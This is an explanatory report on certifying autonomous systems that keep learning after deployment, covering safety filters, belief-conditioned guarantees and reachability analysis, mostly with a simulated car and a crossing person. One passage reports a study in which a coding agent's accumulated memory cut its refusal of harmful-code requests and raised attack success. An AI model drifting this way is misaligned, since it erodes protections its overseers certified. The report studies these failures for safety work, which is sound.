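# Certifying AI systems whose beliefs will change after deployment

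## What a safety guarantee says about a system that keeps learning

A safety guarantee for an autonomous system is an argument, usually mathematical, that the system will avoid a specified class of accidents as long as certain conditions hold. Control engineers construct these arguments for aircraft, robots and self-driving cars, mostly before the machine enters service, and call them safety certificates. A regulator or the manufacturer's own safety staff then decide whether to accept a certificate.

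Many systems now keep learning while they are in use. A self-driving car revises its guess about what a person at the roadside is going to do. A language-model agent, which can run code or send messages, carries notes from one task into the next. After four seconds or a month of use, a system may be acting on quite different information from what it had when the engineers analysed it.

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates a small scene of this kind. A car on a highway approaches a person crossing, and its software cannot tell whether the person is on foot or riding a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle ridden standing up. A pedestrian can cross at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, while a Segway rider can reach 8 metres per second but in only one direction. The person's type, pedestrian or Segway rider, is a hidden characteristic that limits what they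 can do.

### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee for this car might be that it never hits the person or leaves the road, provided that it starts in any of a listed set of states, the road is dry, and the person keeps within the speed limits of one type or the other. A certifier can question each part of this guarantee separately.

The failure set contains the states that count as a safety violation, such as a car hitting a person or leaving the road. Engineers usually encode it with a margin function *g*(*x*), such as the distance to the nearest collision, which is negative exactly when the state *x* lies in the failure set. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) applies the vocabulary of control engineering to conversations between people and AI systems, and points out that the failure set is much harder to encode for a chatbot than for a car, where it is a matter of geometry. A driver-assistance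 system can detect a collision, whereas a chatbot may get no sign that an answer has hurt someone. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore distinguish the states in which a person has been harmed from the states in which the AI assesses that harm may have occurred. A system can only enforce a guarantee about the second set, so the guarantee doesn't cover any harm the system fails to recognise.

A guarantee's horizon is the length of time it covers. Some guarantees cover a fixed number of steps, and others have no time limit. An unlimited horizon is often more convenient because a car's journey, for example, usually lasts longer than the few seconds its software plans ahead.

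A safety guarantee also depends on assumptions about what the world may do. *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field by Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), writes the motion of a system as *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *d*ₖ), where *u* is the control that the machine chooses and *d* is a disturbance, such as wind, a worn motor or an error in the model. The guarantee covers only disturbances from a stated set. Where the uncertainty comes from another agent, the analysis assumes that agent will act as harmfully as its permitted actions allow. Real pedestrians rarely try to cause a crash, but the assumption means the engineer doesn't have to know how likely each movement is. Together, all such conditions form what the car industry calls the operational design domain. Hsu and colleagues use this idea to answer the complaint that safety guarantees promise the impossible, since a guarantee only describes what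 will happen inside the domain.

Finally, the claim may hold always or with a stated probability. A robust guarantee requires *x*ₖ to stay out of the failure set at every step, for every permitted sequence of disturbances. A probabilistic guarantee requires this only with probability at least 1 − δ. Hsu and colleagues consider the probabilistic form suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are wary of it for cars, where an acceptable average can hide the rare and extreme events that matter most.

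The meaning of a probabilistic guarantee depends on the period it covers and on what is treated as random. If the chance of failure is limited to 0.1% at each step, a system that takes ten steps a second can still have a chance of failure as high as 60% over one minute, or 600 steps. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) bounds the chance of failure over starting states drawn at random from the certified set. Such a bound can hold even if a few particular starting states lead to a crash every time.

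### Safe sets and safety filters

The list of starting states needs care, because a system can be outside the failure set and still be unable to avoid entering it. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second each second, needs 40 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry blocks the whole road 30 metres ahead, the car has not yet hit anything, but no choice of control will prevent a crash.

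A guarantee therefore has to start from a safe set, the states from which some policy (a rule that picks an action in each state) can avoid the failure set for as long as the guarantee runs. For an unlimited horizon, engineers look for a set Ω that does not overlap the failure set and a policy π that keeps the system inside Ω. If *x* is in Ω, the next state *f*(*x*, π(*x*), *d*) must also be in Ω for every permitted *d*. Proving this for one step from every state in Ω proves that a system that starts in Ω and follows π never reaches the failure set.

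*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), uses the term "safety certificate" more strictly, to mean a function *h* that is non-negative on a set of safe states the system can be kept inside. Checking every path the system might take is impossible, but with *h* it is enough to check individual states. When *h* is smooth and the time horizon is unlimited, it is enough that at every point on the edge of the set, where *h* equals zero, some available control keeps *h* from falling.

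Finding some safe set is easy. A robot parked in an empty room can stay in one by never moving. Hsu and colleagues recall early self-driving prototypes that could not find a safe gap in moderately busy highway traffic and took the off-ramp instead. So engineers want the largest safe set they can get and a machine that moves freely inside it.

A safety filter is the usual way to allow that. It checks each action that the main policy proposes and replaces it with a safer one when needed. It has three parts:

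- a fallback policy, which aims only at avoiding failure, for instance by braking hard;
- a monitor, which works out whether the fallback policy could still keep the system safe after the proposed action;
- a rule for intervening, which lets the action through if the monitor's answer is yes and otherwise substitutes one that passes.

If the fallback policy can keep the system safe at the start, and the filter allows only actions after which the fallback policy can still keep it safe, then the fallback policy will always be able to do so. The filter may intervene by switching abruptly to the fallback, which can make the machine jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe set, or by looking for the permitted action closest to the one proposed. In either case the proof doesn't depend on any assumption about the main policy, so engineers can retrain that policy as often as they like without affecting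 the guarantee, provided that no part of the filter depends on it.

The filter depends on its model of the world. Borquez and Fisac (2026) tested this in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* with a simulated racing car whose learned driving policy crashed in 45 of 60 laps without a filter. No filtered car crashed when the tyre friction matched what the filter assumed. When they lowered the friction without updating the filter's model, the car crashed in 10 of 60 laps with a permissive filter, which intervened late, but completed every lap with a cautious one. These are preliminary results from one simulator, but they illustrate that a guarantee no longer holds outside its assumptions, and that whether the system stays safe then depends on how much margin the filter left.

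### Beliefs, and states that include them

The filter used the wrong value for friction, which is fixed. The car can, however, find out what type of person is crossing the road, and we need three more terms to describe this.

A belief is the set of probabilities a system currently assigns to what it does not know. The update rule turns the current belief and a new observation into the next belief. Hu and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each type by how likely that type was to move as the person just did, then rescales the results to add up to one.

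Suppose the car starts at 50% pedestrian and 50% Segway rider. In the simulation each type has a bell-shaped distribution of velocities centred on the middle of its range, which is 0 for the pedestrian and 4 metres per second in the Segway's direction for the rider. Let both curves have a standard deviation of 2 metres per second (a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic). The car observes the person moving at 1 metre per second in the Segway's direction. The pedestrian's curve at that speed stands at 0.88 of its peak, the rider's at 0.32. So:

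- pedestrian: 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44
- Segway rider: 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16
- new probability of a pedestrian: 0.44 ÷ (0.44 + 0.16) = 0.73

A second identical observation raises the probability that the person is a pedestrian to 0.88 and lowers the probability of a Segway rider to 0.12. If the person had kept moving at 2 metres per second, halfway between the two centres, the curves would have been equally high and the belief would have stayed at 50–50. Both types can move at that speed, so a person could deliberately hide their type from the car. In one of the simulated encounters, the opponent similarly hid its type by alternating between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider.

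The information state, written *z* = (*x*, *b*), is the physical state together with the belief. For the car and the crossing person, this is eight numbers: five for the car's motion, two for the person's position and one for the probability that the person is a pedestrian. The next information state depends only on the current one, the actions taken, and bounded noise. Anyone who has the update rule can therefore work out which beliefs the car could reach and which movements would lead to them, even though nobody can know before deployment what the car will believe at a given moment. This means a safe set can be a set of information states. The same positions and speeds may be safe if the car has already recognised a pedestrian but unsafe if it is still unsure.

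### What can change after deployment

"The system keeps learning" can mean several things, and a certifier needs to know which of them is going on.

The car above changes its belief while its update rule stays as shipped. Road testing shows how the car behaves under the beliefs that the people in the test produce, but other people may produce different ones. Hu and colleagues ran a version of the car that trusted whichever type was currently most likely. With the same software in both cases, the car failed in 5.2% of 1,000 simulated runs against an opponent trained to cause failures using physical positions alone, and in 40.7% when the opponent's training also included the car's belief.

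In a language-model agent, the stored context or memory can change while the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same. Such an agent usually has no explicit table of probabilities to inspect, so *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures belief through the model's answers to questions and its choices of action. It counts any change in these after context has built up as a belief shift. The effect on safety can be large. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a coding agent that worked through three rounds of ordinary software tasks and distilled strategies from them into its memory. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code with an empty memory but only 54.4% with the strategies in its context, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The experiment compared a full memory with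 an empty one, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the content of the strategies and how much from the extra text alone. Either way, a certifier who tested the agent before deployment would have measured the 99.4% refusal rate.

The weights or the update rule can also change. A carmaker that retrains the network predicting how people move has replaced the update rule, so any analysis of which beliefs the system could reach under the old rule no longer applies. Shao and colleagues examined language models that had trained themselves on coding problems they had generated, and found that every one scored lower on safety afterwards. Testing the shipped version cannot establish how a later version will behave, because the later version does not exist yet.

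In their research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that certification based only on a snapshot taken before deployment suits such systems poorly. That seems right, though the remedy depends on how the system's beliefs change. If they change by a known update rule, an engineer can analyse future beliefs in advance. If they change through an agent's memory, there are far too many possible contents to enumerate. If the system receives new weights, it needs new evidence of safety.

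### The choice facing a certifier

A certificate could ignore learning and assume a fixed worst case, in which every action thought possible at design time stays possible. The car would then guard against a dash at 8 metres per second even after watching someone stroll for ten seconds. The alternative is a belief-conditioned guarantee, whose assumptions about the world tighten or loosen as the system's belief changes. Hu and colleagues set aside a type's movements while its probability is below a threshold and restore them as soon as it rises back. With their 20% threshold, the two observations above would be enough to set aside the Segway rider's movements. The car could then pass sooner, but the guarantee would depend on the inference hypothesis, the assumption that a person never takes an action explained only by types the system currently considers very unlikely.

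According to Hu and colleagues, most existing methods simplify the analysis by treating the system's current belief as permanent. For example, a car that predicts another driver will stay in lane plans as though the driver always will. This can make the car needlessly cautious, because the analysis leaves out everything the car is about to learn, and in bad cases it leads to a crash. This raises the question of whether a certificate should assume a fixed worst case or be conditioned on the beliefs the system will come to hold.

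Three tools are relevant to this question. Reachability analysis computes the states from which a system can stay safe whatever its opponent does within the permitted limits. Bayesian planning weighs possible futures by their probability and chooses actions according to what the system knows. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a classic account of it. Runtime monitoring, part of the approach described in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), checks during operation whether a stated condition still holds, so that a safer controller can take over when it does not.

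## Choosing between a fixed worst case and the system's future beliefs

The choice comes down to which of a person's possible movements the car must be ready for, and for how long. There are four main answers, and Hu and colleagues programmed a simulated car with each of them:

- Trust the most likely type. The car plans as though the person certainly belongs to whichever type currently has the highest probability.
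- Drop the types that are unlikely now. The car ignores any type whose probability is below a threshold and guards against the rest. Hu and colleagues call this contingency planning.
- Guard against every type forever. This is the fixed worst case.
- Guard against the types that will still be plausible at each future moment. Engineers work out in advance how the car's belief could change as the person moves, and the car must be ready for a type whenever its probability would reach the threshold. This produces a belief-conditioned guarantee.

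A car can ignore the types that are currently unlikely, or it can use a belief-conditioned guarantee. Both approaches use the same threshold and guard against the same movements at any instant. However, the first assumes in each calculation that the car's current belief will never change, while the belief-conditioned guarantee accounts for the beliefs the car may hold later.

### The inference hypothesis

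Let *U*(*x*, θ) be the set of movements open to type θ when the physical state is *x*, let *b*(θ) be the probability that the car assigns to that type, and let ε(θ) be the type's threshold. The car guards against the set

*Û*(*x*, *b*) = all movements that belong to *U*(*x*, θ) for at least one type θ with *b*(θ) ≥ ε(θ).

The inference hypothesis is that the person's movement *u*ₜ lies in *Û*(*x*ₜ, *b*ₜ) at every step *t*. If it holds and the car starts from an information state in the computed safe set, the car has a policy that avoids failure for any movements the hypothesis allows.

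The hypothesis is that the car learns quickly enough that, by the time someone does what only a Segway rider could do, it will already have given that type a probability of at least ε. This doesn't mean that the car's belief restrains anyone. A Segway rider moving at walking pace doesn't break the hypothesis, however sure the car is that the rider is on foot, because a pedestrian could move in the same way. Hu and colleagues give the example of a car that is initially almost certain that people do not cross highways. By the time a person begins to cross, the car's observations should already have raised the probability it gives to a crossing. The safety calculation also accounts in advance for a dropped type's movements returning to *Û* when that type's probability recovers.

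The threshold reflects how much the designers trust the car's inference. With a threshold of zero, every type stays in the calculation whatever the car observes, which is the same as the fixed worst case. If all types share one threshold, its upper limit is one divided by the number of types. Above that, a car that assigns every type equal probability would guard against none of them. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by testing the inference on a large dataset.

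### A worked example

A car travels at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. A person ahead is walking towards a point on the car's path. The person is either slow, with a top speed of 2 metres per second, or fast, with a top speed of 8, and the car initially considers the two equally likely. Every 5 metres, or half a second, the car's camera classifies the person's gait as slow or fast and is right three times out of four. The threshold is 0.2.

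Each reading multiplies the odds by three in favour of the type it points to. Suppose the car first sees the person from 20 metres away. A slow reading at 15 metres changes the odds on the fast type from 1:1 to 1:3, a probability of 0.25, and another at 10 metres changes them to 1:9, or 0.10. Ten metres is the last point at which the car could stop, and the fast type is now below the threshold, so driving on is an option. If the car had first seen the person from 15 metres, it would have had only one reading by this point. The fast type would still have been at 0.25, and the car would have had to brake.

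Before driving on, the car must also allow for the next reading, which could bring the fast type back. Suppose the car needs one more second to pass and the person is 6 metres from the crossing point. For the half second before the next reading, the hypothesis permits only slow movements, which can bring the person no closer than 5 metres. If that reading is fast, the probability of the fast type rises to 0.25 and the person may now run, but a run at 8 metres per second covers only 4 metres in the remaining half second, so the car passes safely.

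If the person is 4.5 metres away instead, the same sequence leaves 3.5 metres to cover in the last half second, and a fast person can reach the crossing point before the car. The inference hypothesis has held throughout, yet there is a crash. A car that considers only its present belief drives into this trap, whereas one that works through its future beliefs brakes at the 10-metre mark. The four policies behave as follows at that mark:

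| Policy | One slow reading (0.25), person 6 m away | Two slow readings (0.10), person 6 m away | Two slow readings (0.10), person 4.5 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most likely type | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| Drop the types that are unlikely now | Brake | Drive on | Drive on |
| Guard against every type forever | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Guard against the types that will still be plausible | Brake | Drive on | Brake |

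A person who sends mixed signals makes the car stop but does not cause a crash. One slow and one fast reading, in either order, leave the belief at 50–50 at the 10-metre mark, so the car brakes. If the signals keep alternating, the car keeps waiting. Consistent deception is more dangerous, because a fast person could imitate a slow gait for two readings and then sprint from 6 metres away just as the car decides to drive on. That sprint violates the inference hypothesis, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

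A wrong prior (the belief the car starts with) can do harm even when nobody is deceiving the car. Suppose the car initially gives the fast type a probability of 0.05 and the person is fast. One fast reading raises the probability to 0.14 and a second raises it to 0.32, so the car ignores the fast type for two steps while all the evidence points towards it. If the car first saw the person from 20 metres, it starts considering the fast type again at 10 metres, just in time to brake. If it first saw the person from 15 metres, it does so at 5 metres, too late to stop. A car that started at 50–50 would have reached 0.75 after one reading and braked.

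The threshold of 0.2 is not a probability of failure. A fast person looks slow twice in a row in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of cases. If half of the people the car meets are fast, then 10% of those it sees as slow twice are fast. The share of these encounters that end in a crash depends on how often a fast person starts to run at the wrong moment, which the threshold does not affect. The 6.25% figure assumes that the camera's errors are independent. If a hedge hides the person's legs both times, the second reading adds almost no information and the figure is closer to 25%.

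Lowering the threshold reduces these errors, but the car then needs to see further ahead. With a threshold of 0.05, it needs three slow readings before it can drive on, which requires a view of 25 metres. A fast person would give three slow readings in 1.6% of cases. With a threshold of 0.01, the car needs five slow readings and a view of 35 metres, and the figure falls to 0.1%. The car also stops more often for slow people, who are no danger to it, because their chance of giving an unbroken run of slow readings falls from 56% for two readings to 42% for three and 24% for five.

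### Planning to know by a certain time

Contingency planning has a broader meaning in robotics, where the plan splits into branches when a person's intention becomes clear. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three drivers approaching a jaywalker who might turn back. A risk-taking driver assumes the jaywalker will go in the more likely direction, and a risk-averse driver stops. An experienced driver expects the jaywalker's intention to become clear soon, and chooses a first move that allows the driver to continue safely either way.

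The branching time is when the plan splits, and both extremes cause problems. When Peters and colleagues simulated a car that never expected to learn more, it slowed sharply because the jaywalker might block either side of the road. A car that branches immediately has to guess which side will be blocked, and if both are equally likely, it ends up on a collision course half the time.

Modelling exactly how the belief will change usually makes the problem too hard to solve. Peters and colleagues therefore hold the belief fixed until the branching time and treat the person's intention as certain afterwards. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) also assumes this certainty. *Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (2026) uses several branching times, because different people's intentions may become clear at different times.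 This describes a busy junction better, but the method still assumes that each uncertainty is resolved by its branching time. In the worked example, the two readings disagree in 37.5% of encounters, leaving the car no more certain of the person's intention at the 10-metre mark than it was at the start.

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, measured the effect of setting the branching time too early. Their simulated car had to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that might go straight or turn. When the plan branched after 0.33 seconds and the prior favoured the wrong manoeuvre, the average closest distance between the cars was −1.55 metres, which means they overlapped. Even with a 50–50 prior, it was −0.76 metres.

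They then calculated a safer branching time from the longest a driver could take to reveal the manoeuvre, treating the belief as something the driver controls through their movements. With this later branching time, the average closest distance was between 0.54 and 0.58 metres whatever the prior. Guarding against both manoeuvres throughout kept the cars slightly further apart, at 0.73 metres, but left the robot car 6.9 metres short of its goal on average, compared with 3.4 metres for the branching plan with a 50–50 prior.

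This calculation has to limit how oddly the driver can behave, because a driver free to do anything could abandon the manoeuvre and send mixed signals indefinitely. Bajcsy and colleagues excluded any action with a modelled probability below 0.27 for a driver making that manoeuvre. A certifier who accepts the branching time is therefore also relying on that limit.

### The price of a fixed worst case

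A guarantee based on a fixed worst case has no prior or threshold to get wrong, and nobody can make the system less cautious by deceiving it. If the system can still do its job under such a guarantee, there is little reason to accept a more complicated one.

A policy designed for a fixed worst case often can't complete its task. In *From Gambits to Assurances*, Hu (2025) asks whether it is enough for a car to avoid hitting a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time if it does so only by always stopping and waiting for the cyclist to move. In the larger of Hu and colleagues' simulations of the highway crossing, the worst-case policy usually ran out of time before it got past the person. Stopping can also be dangerous. If the failure set covers only collisions with the person ahead, a certificate could approve a car that stops on a highway and is hit from behind.

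Ordinary drivers don't meet the worst-case standard either. Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of cars and checked whether the drivers entered states that a worst-case analysis counts as unsafe. They found that the analysis was more conservative than real drivers, even when it considered only the range of steering and acceleration that the other driver was about to use. This suggests that a car built to this standard would keep interrupting manoeuvres that other road users expect it to make. It doesn't prove that the drivers were safe, since people take risks that usually don't end in a crash.

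A fixed worst case also covers only the possibilities that someone thought to list. In the worked example, if the person is 10 metres from the crossing point when the car is at the 10-metre mark, even the worst-case analysis lets the car drive on, because a fast person covers only 8 metres in the second that the car needs. But a cyclist travelling at 12 metres per second, who is not on the list, would reach the crossing point before the car. A belief-conditioned guarantee built on the same list has the same gap, so such omissions are no reason to prefer one kind of guarantee to the other.

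### Updating safe sets during operation

Several methods fall between the two. They narrow or widen the assumptions as evidence comes in, but they don't calculate how later evidence will change those assumptions.

Tian and colleagues built a safety monitor that estimates whether another driver tends to lead or to give way, and how well its model of drivers explains that driver's behavior. The monitor discards future movements with very low probability under the model and guards against the rest. When the driver stops behaving as the model predicts, more movements become probable enough to guard against, and the monitor returns to the full worst case.

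Tian and colleagues tested the monitor in a simulated roundabout, with 20 encounters for each kind of driver. With a driver who behaved as modelled, the override rate (how often the safety controller took over) was 4.7, compared with 23.3 under the full worst case. With a distracted driver whom the model didn't fit, the rates were almost the same, at 41.7 and 42.1. None of these tests ended in a collision. When they removed the estimate of how well the model fitted, 25% of encounters with the distracted driver ended in a collision, so most of the protection came from detecting that the model was wrong. However, the samples are small, and zero collisions in 20 encounters is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14%.

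Recalculating a safe set during operation can take too long. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) does the calculation beforehand for a range of conditions. It treats a quantity that might change, such as wind strength or how sharply a vehicle can turn, as an extra coordinate of the state. During operation, the vehicle estimates this quantity and looks up the matching safe set. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses the same technique in two driving examples to update the region that a person could reach.

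The calculation holds the extra coordinate constant, so the vehicle leaves no safety margin for changes that haven't happened yet. In one of Borquez and colleagues' simulations, a vehicle is avoiding a pursuer when an engine failure halves its maximum turn rate. A controller that kept using the old safe set caused a collision. When the controller instead looked up the new set, it detected that the vehicle was already in an unsafe state and began evading at once. The vehicle narrowly escaped, and only because the engine recovered in time. Borquez and colleagues offer no formal guarantee because a neural network approximates their safe sets.

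Updating works better when the unknown quantity is a fixed property of the machine. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, by Shih, Meier and Rai, considers robots whose own mass or centre of mass is uncertain. The robot starts with a conservative safe set and revises it as its movements reveal how its body behaves. A robot arm's mass doesn't change with the robot's beliefs about it, so the robot can operate less cautiously as evidence builds up, with less risk of a sudden reversal. A person crossing the road, by contrast, can change speed at any moment, perhaps in response to the car.

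### Anticipating uncertainty, and misjudging it

A system that anticipates its future beliefs is not always bolder than one that doesn't. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) deals with uncertainty about position rather than type. Its safety filter calculates in advance how a vehicle's uncertainty will grow or shrink as it moves. Paudel and Borquez compared it with filters that add a constant safety margin and with one that does not anticipate future measurements.

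In one test, a simulated car found its position from a beacon whose signal became noisier with distance. It had to drive away from the beacon and around an obstacle. The anticipating filter prevented every collision in 2,000 runs and intervened in 29% of time steps. A filter with a constant margin large enough for the greatest uncertainty also prevented every collision, but it left the car less free to move, intervening in 49% of time steps.

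A simulated chase with very noisy sensors gave a different result. Collision rates were between 0.1% and 2.5% with the anticipating filter, depending on the initial uncertainty, and between 4.1% and 10.7% with the constant margins. But the anticipating filter intervened in 91% to 100% of runs, far more often than the others, because it predicted that the vehicle would remain unsure of its pursuer's position, which called for more caution. A belief-conditioned guarantee can let a system act more freely only if the system will learn something useful in time.

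Paudel and Borquez's guarantee also requires the vehicle's estimate of its own uncertainty to be correct. If the vehicle is overconfident, the stated probability of safety no longer applies. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu argues that the inference hypothesis may likewise be too strong to hold in practice, because the system may recognise a type too late or the designers may have chosen the thresholds or the permitted movements badly. When Hu ran 20,000 simulated encounters with an opponent trained to cause failures, the inference failed in only 475 of them, but 338 of those ended in a safety failure. When the inference is unreliable, Hu recommends switching to a more conservative filter that ignores beliefs, which requires a way to detect the unreliability.

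Errors can come from the prior or from the observation model, the part of the update rule that states how each type is likely to behave. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) warns that observation models are difficult to specify and that priors may be wrong. In the worked example, the observation model is the assumption that the camera is right three times out of four. If the true figure for fast people is two out of three, a fast person looks slow twice in 11% of cases instead of 6.25%, and the car cannot detect the mistake from its own calculations.

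A certifier can at least check whether the system could learn quickly enough under the model it has. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated the shortest time in which a robot in a simulated bookshop could discover that a person was not heading for the door as predicted. With a 50–50 prior, that time ranged from 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, depending on where the person started. It was longest in cramped corners, where any step that avoided the shelves was also compatible with walking to the door. Discovery took longer if the robot began very confident in its prediction. If a robot needs at least 2.7 seconds to notice its mistake but could hit someone within two, a belief-conditioned guarantee for that corner has to require the robot to slow down before it has any evidence that its prediction is wrong.

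Thresholds can also differ by type, so a certifier doesn't have to trust the inference equally for all of them. Designers could set the threshold to zero for a child who might run into the road, so that the car never rules out that possibility, and still let it rule out the Segway rider after a few clear observations. The car would then be as cautious as under a fixed worst case wherever a child could reach its path, and would benefit from what it learns only elsewhere.

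## Computing which states are safe with reachability analysis

Each of these guarantees depends on computing a safe set. The worked example had few enough sequences of events to check by hand. For real vehicles, engineers can use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which starts from the failure set and works backwards to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. The remaining states form the safe set.

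### The value function

The margin function *g*(*x*) measures how far the system is from failure in state *x*. The value function *V*(*x*) is the lowest margin the system will reach if it starts from *x* and follows the policy that keeps that lowest margin as high as possible.

The earlier example of a car approaching a stationary lorry shows the difference between the margin and the value. At *v* metres per second, the car needs *v*²/10 metres to stop. If the lorry is *d* metres ahead, the margin is *d* and the value *V* is *d* − *v*²/10. At 20 metres per second and a distance of 30 metres, the margin is 30 but the value is −10, because the car needs 40 metres to stop. The safe set contains the states where *V* is zero or more. No larger safe set is possible, because every policy leads to failure from a state with a negative value.

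Few systems have a formula this simple, so engineers build the value function up one step at a time. The lowest margin from now on is either the margin now or the lowest margin from the next state onwards, whichever is smaller. If *a* is the car's action and *f* gives the next state, this becomes

*V*(*x*) = min { *g*(*x*), maxₐ *V*(*f*(*x*, *a*)) }.

In most planning problems, rewards add up over time, so high rewards later can make up for low ones earlier. Here the worst moment determines the value, and nothing the car does afterwards can raise it.

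### A game against an opponent

In the 1950s Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied pursuit and evasion as games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The Isaacs equation adds the opponent's movement *u* to the calculation:

*V*(*x*) = min { *g*(*x*), maxₐ minᵤ *V*(*f*(*x*, *a*, *u*)) }.

The movement *u* can be anything in a fixed set *U*(*x*), which contains every movement open to any type. It is easiest to read the equation from the inside out:

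- *f*(*x*, *a*, *u*) is the state that the two choices lead to.
- minᵤ selects the movement that leaves the car worst off.
- maxₐ selects the car's best action, given that the opponent will reply in this way.
- The outer min compares the result with the margin now, so a collision counts even if the car drives clear afterwards.

Because the max comes before the min, the opponent chooses its movement already knowing the car's action. No real pedestrian has this advantage, so the assumption is conservative. The solution also supplies the parts of a safety filter. The monitor uses the sign of *V* to check whether a state is safe, and the fallback policy takes the maximising action.

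Under this equation, a car could stay safe by stopping forever, so Hu and colleagues use a reach-avoid version, which also requires the car to reach a target. They define a second function ℓ(*x*), which is zero or more exactly when the car has reached the target, and replace the second term in the braces with max { ℓ(*x*), maxₐ minᵤ *V*(*f*(*x*, *a*, *u*)) }. A state now has a value of zero or more only if the car can reach the target without failing on the way.

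To solve either version exactly, or nearly so, a computer divides the state space into a grid. For the version that only avoids failure, it sets *V* equal to *g* at every grid point, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. After *k* rounds, *V* gives the lowest margin the car can secure over the next *k* steps. The computer stops when another round doesn't change *V*. In a racing example by Wang and colleagues, this happened once the calculation covered five seconds of driving.

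### Making the belief part of the state

To take learning into account, Hu and colleagues replace the physical state *x* with the information state *z* = (*x*, *b*). A joint rule *F* gives the next information state: it moves the car and the person according to *f*, and it changes the belief according to the update rule. The belief-space Isaacs equation, in its simpler form without a target, is

*V*(*z*) = min { *g*(*x*), maxₐ minᵤ *V*(*F*(*z*, *a*, *u*)) }.

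The movement *u* now comes from *Û*(*z*), which contains the movements of the types that the car still considers plausible. The margin still depends only on *x*, because a wrong belief doesn't by itself count as a collision. The full equation also takes the worst case over bounded disturbances to the motion and bounded errors in the car's observations.

Under the inference hypothesis, the guarantee holds for the information states where *V* is zero or more. In the reach-avoid version, the guaranteed policy also takes the car to its target.

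The worked example shows how the calculation anticipates a change of belief. The car is at the 10-metre mark after two slow readings, the probability of the fast type is 0.10, and the person is *p* metres from the crossing point. Suppose the car drives on, and let the margin be the person's distance from that point until the car has passed. Working backwards, the person can cover 4 metres in the last half second if the fast type is back in the calculation, or 1 metre if it is not. The person can cover only 1 metre in the half second before that, but the next reading might bring the fast type back. The value of driving on is therefore *p* − 1 − 4 = *p* − 5.

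So the car can drive on if the person is at least 5 metres away. Guarding against every type forever gives *p* − 8, which requires 8 metres. Treating the current belief as permanent gives *p* − 2, and this mistake caused the crash at 4.5 metres.

A belief-conditioned safe set is never smaller than the one for the fixed worst case. To prove this, let *V*_fixed be the value function computed with *U*(*x*) and *V*_belief the one computed with *Û*(*z*), which is always a subset of *U*(*x*). Both functions start equal to *g*. Suppose that after some round *V*_belief is at least as high as *V*_fixed everywhere. In the next round, for any action by the car, the minimum for *V*_belief is taken over a subset of the movements, with values at least as high, so it cannot be lower than the minimum for *V*_fixed. Choosing the best action and comparing the result with *g* preserves this order. *V*_belief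 is therefore at least as high after every round, so any state that is safe under the fixed worst case is also safe under the belief-conditioned one.

This proof concerns the computed set. The states that the belief-conditioned calculation adds are safe only if the inference hypothesis holds, so a certificate with a larger safe set isn't necessarily better.

### Reasons to reveal and to deceive

Once the value depends on the belief, each side can gain by changing what the car believes. The maximising and minimising choices in the equation account for this automatically.

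The first belief update in this report shows why an opponent would deceive the car. Observing a speed of *u* metres per second in the Segway's direction adds 2 − *u* to the natural logarithm of the odds that the person is a pedestrian. If the opponent alternates between 1 and 3 metres per second, the updates add one and then subtract one, so the probability of a pedestrian moves between 50% and 73%. With a 20% threshold, the car can never set aside either type. The opponent can keep alternating, then dash at 8 metres per second when that would do the most damage.

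However, the dash subtracts 6 from the log-odds, so the car can rule out the pedestrian type and no longer has to guard against a step back in the other direction. Learning therefore helps the car even against an opponent that is trying to deceive it.

The opponent in the equation is also more flexible than any real person, because at each step it can move like any type that the car still considers plausible. A real pedestrian cannot suddenly move like a Segway rider, so the calculation includes some attacks that nobody could carry out.

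The car has a reason to make the opponent reveal its type. In one of Hu and colleagues' simulations, the opponent hid its type for the first 4.4 seconds. The car then steered left, and to keep blocking it the opponent had to move in a way that showed it was a pedestrian. A pedestrian could not get back quickly enough, so the car turned right and passed in front. Control engineers call this dual control, because each action both moves the car and gathers information.

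The idea that other people can steer a learning algorithm is older than *Deception Game*. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* had already combined a person's position and the robot's belief in one state. Bajcsy and colleagues used the same kind of state to calculate the learning times described earlier. The target was a belief, such as at least 90% confidence in the person's true goal. The calculation also gives the movements that produce the fastest or slowest learning.

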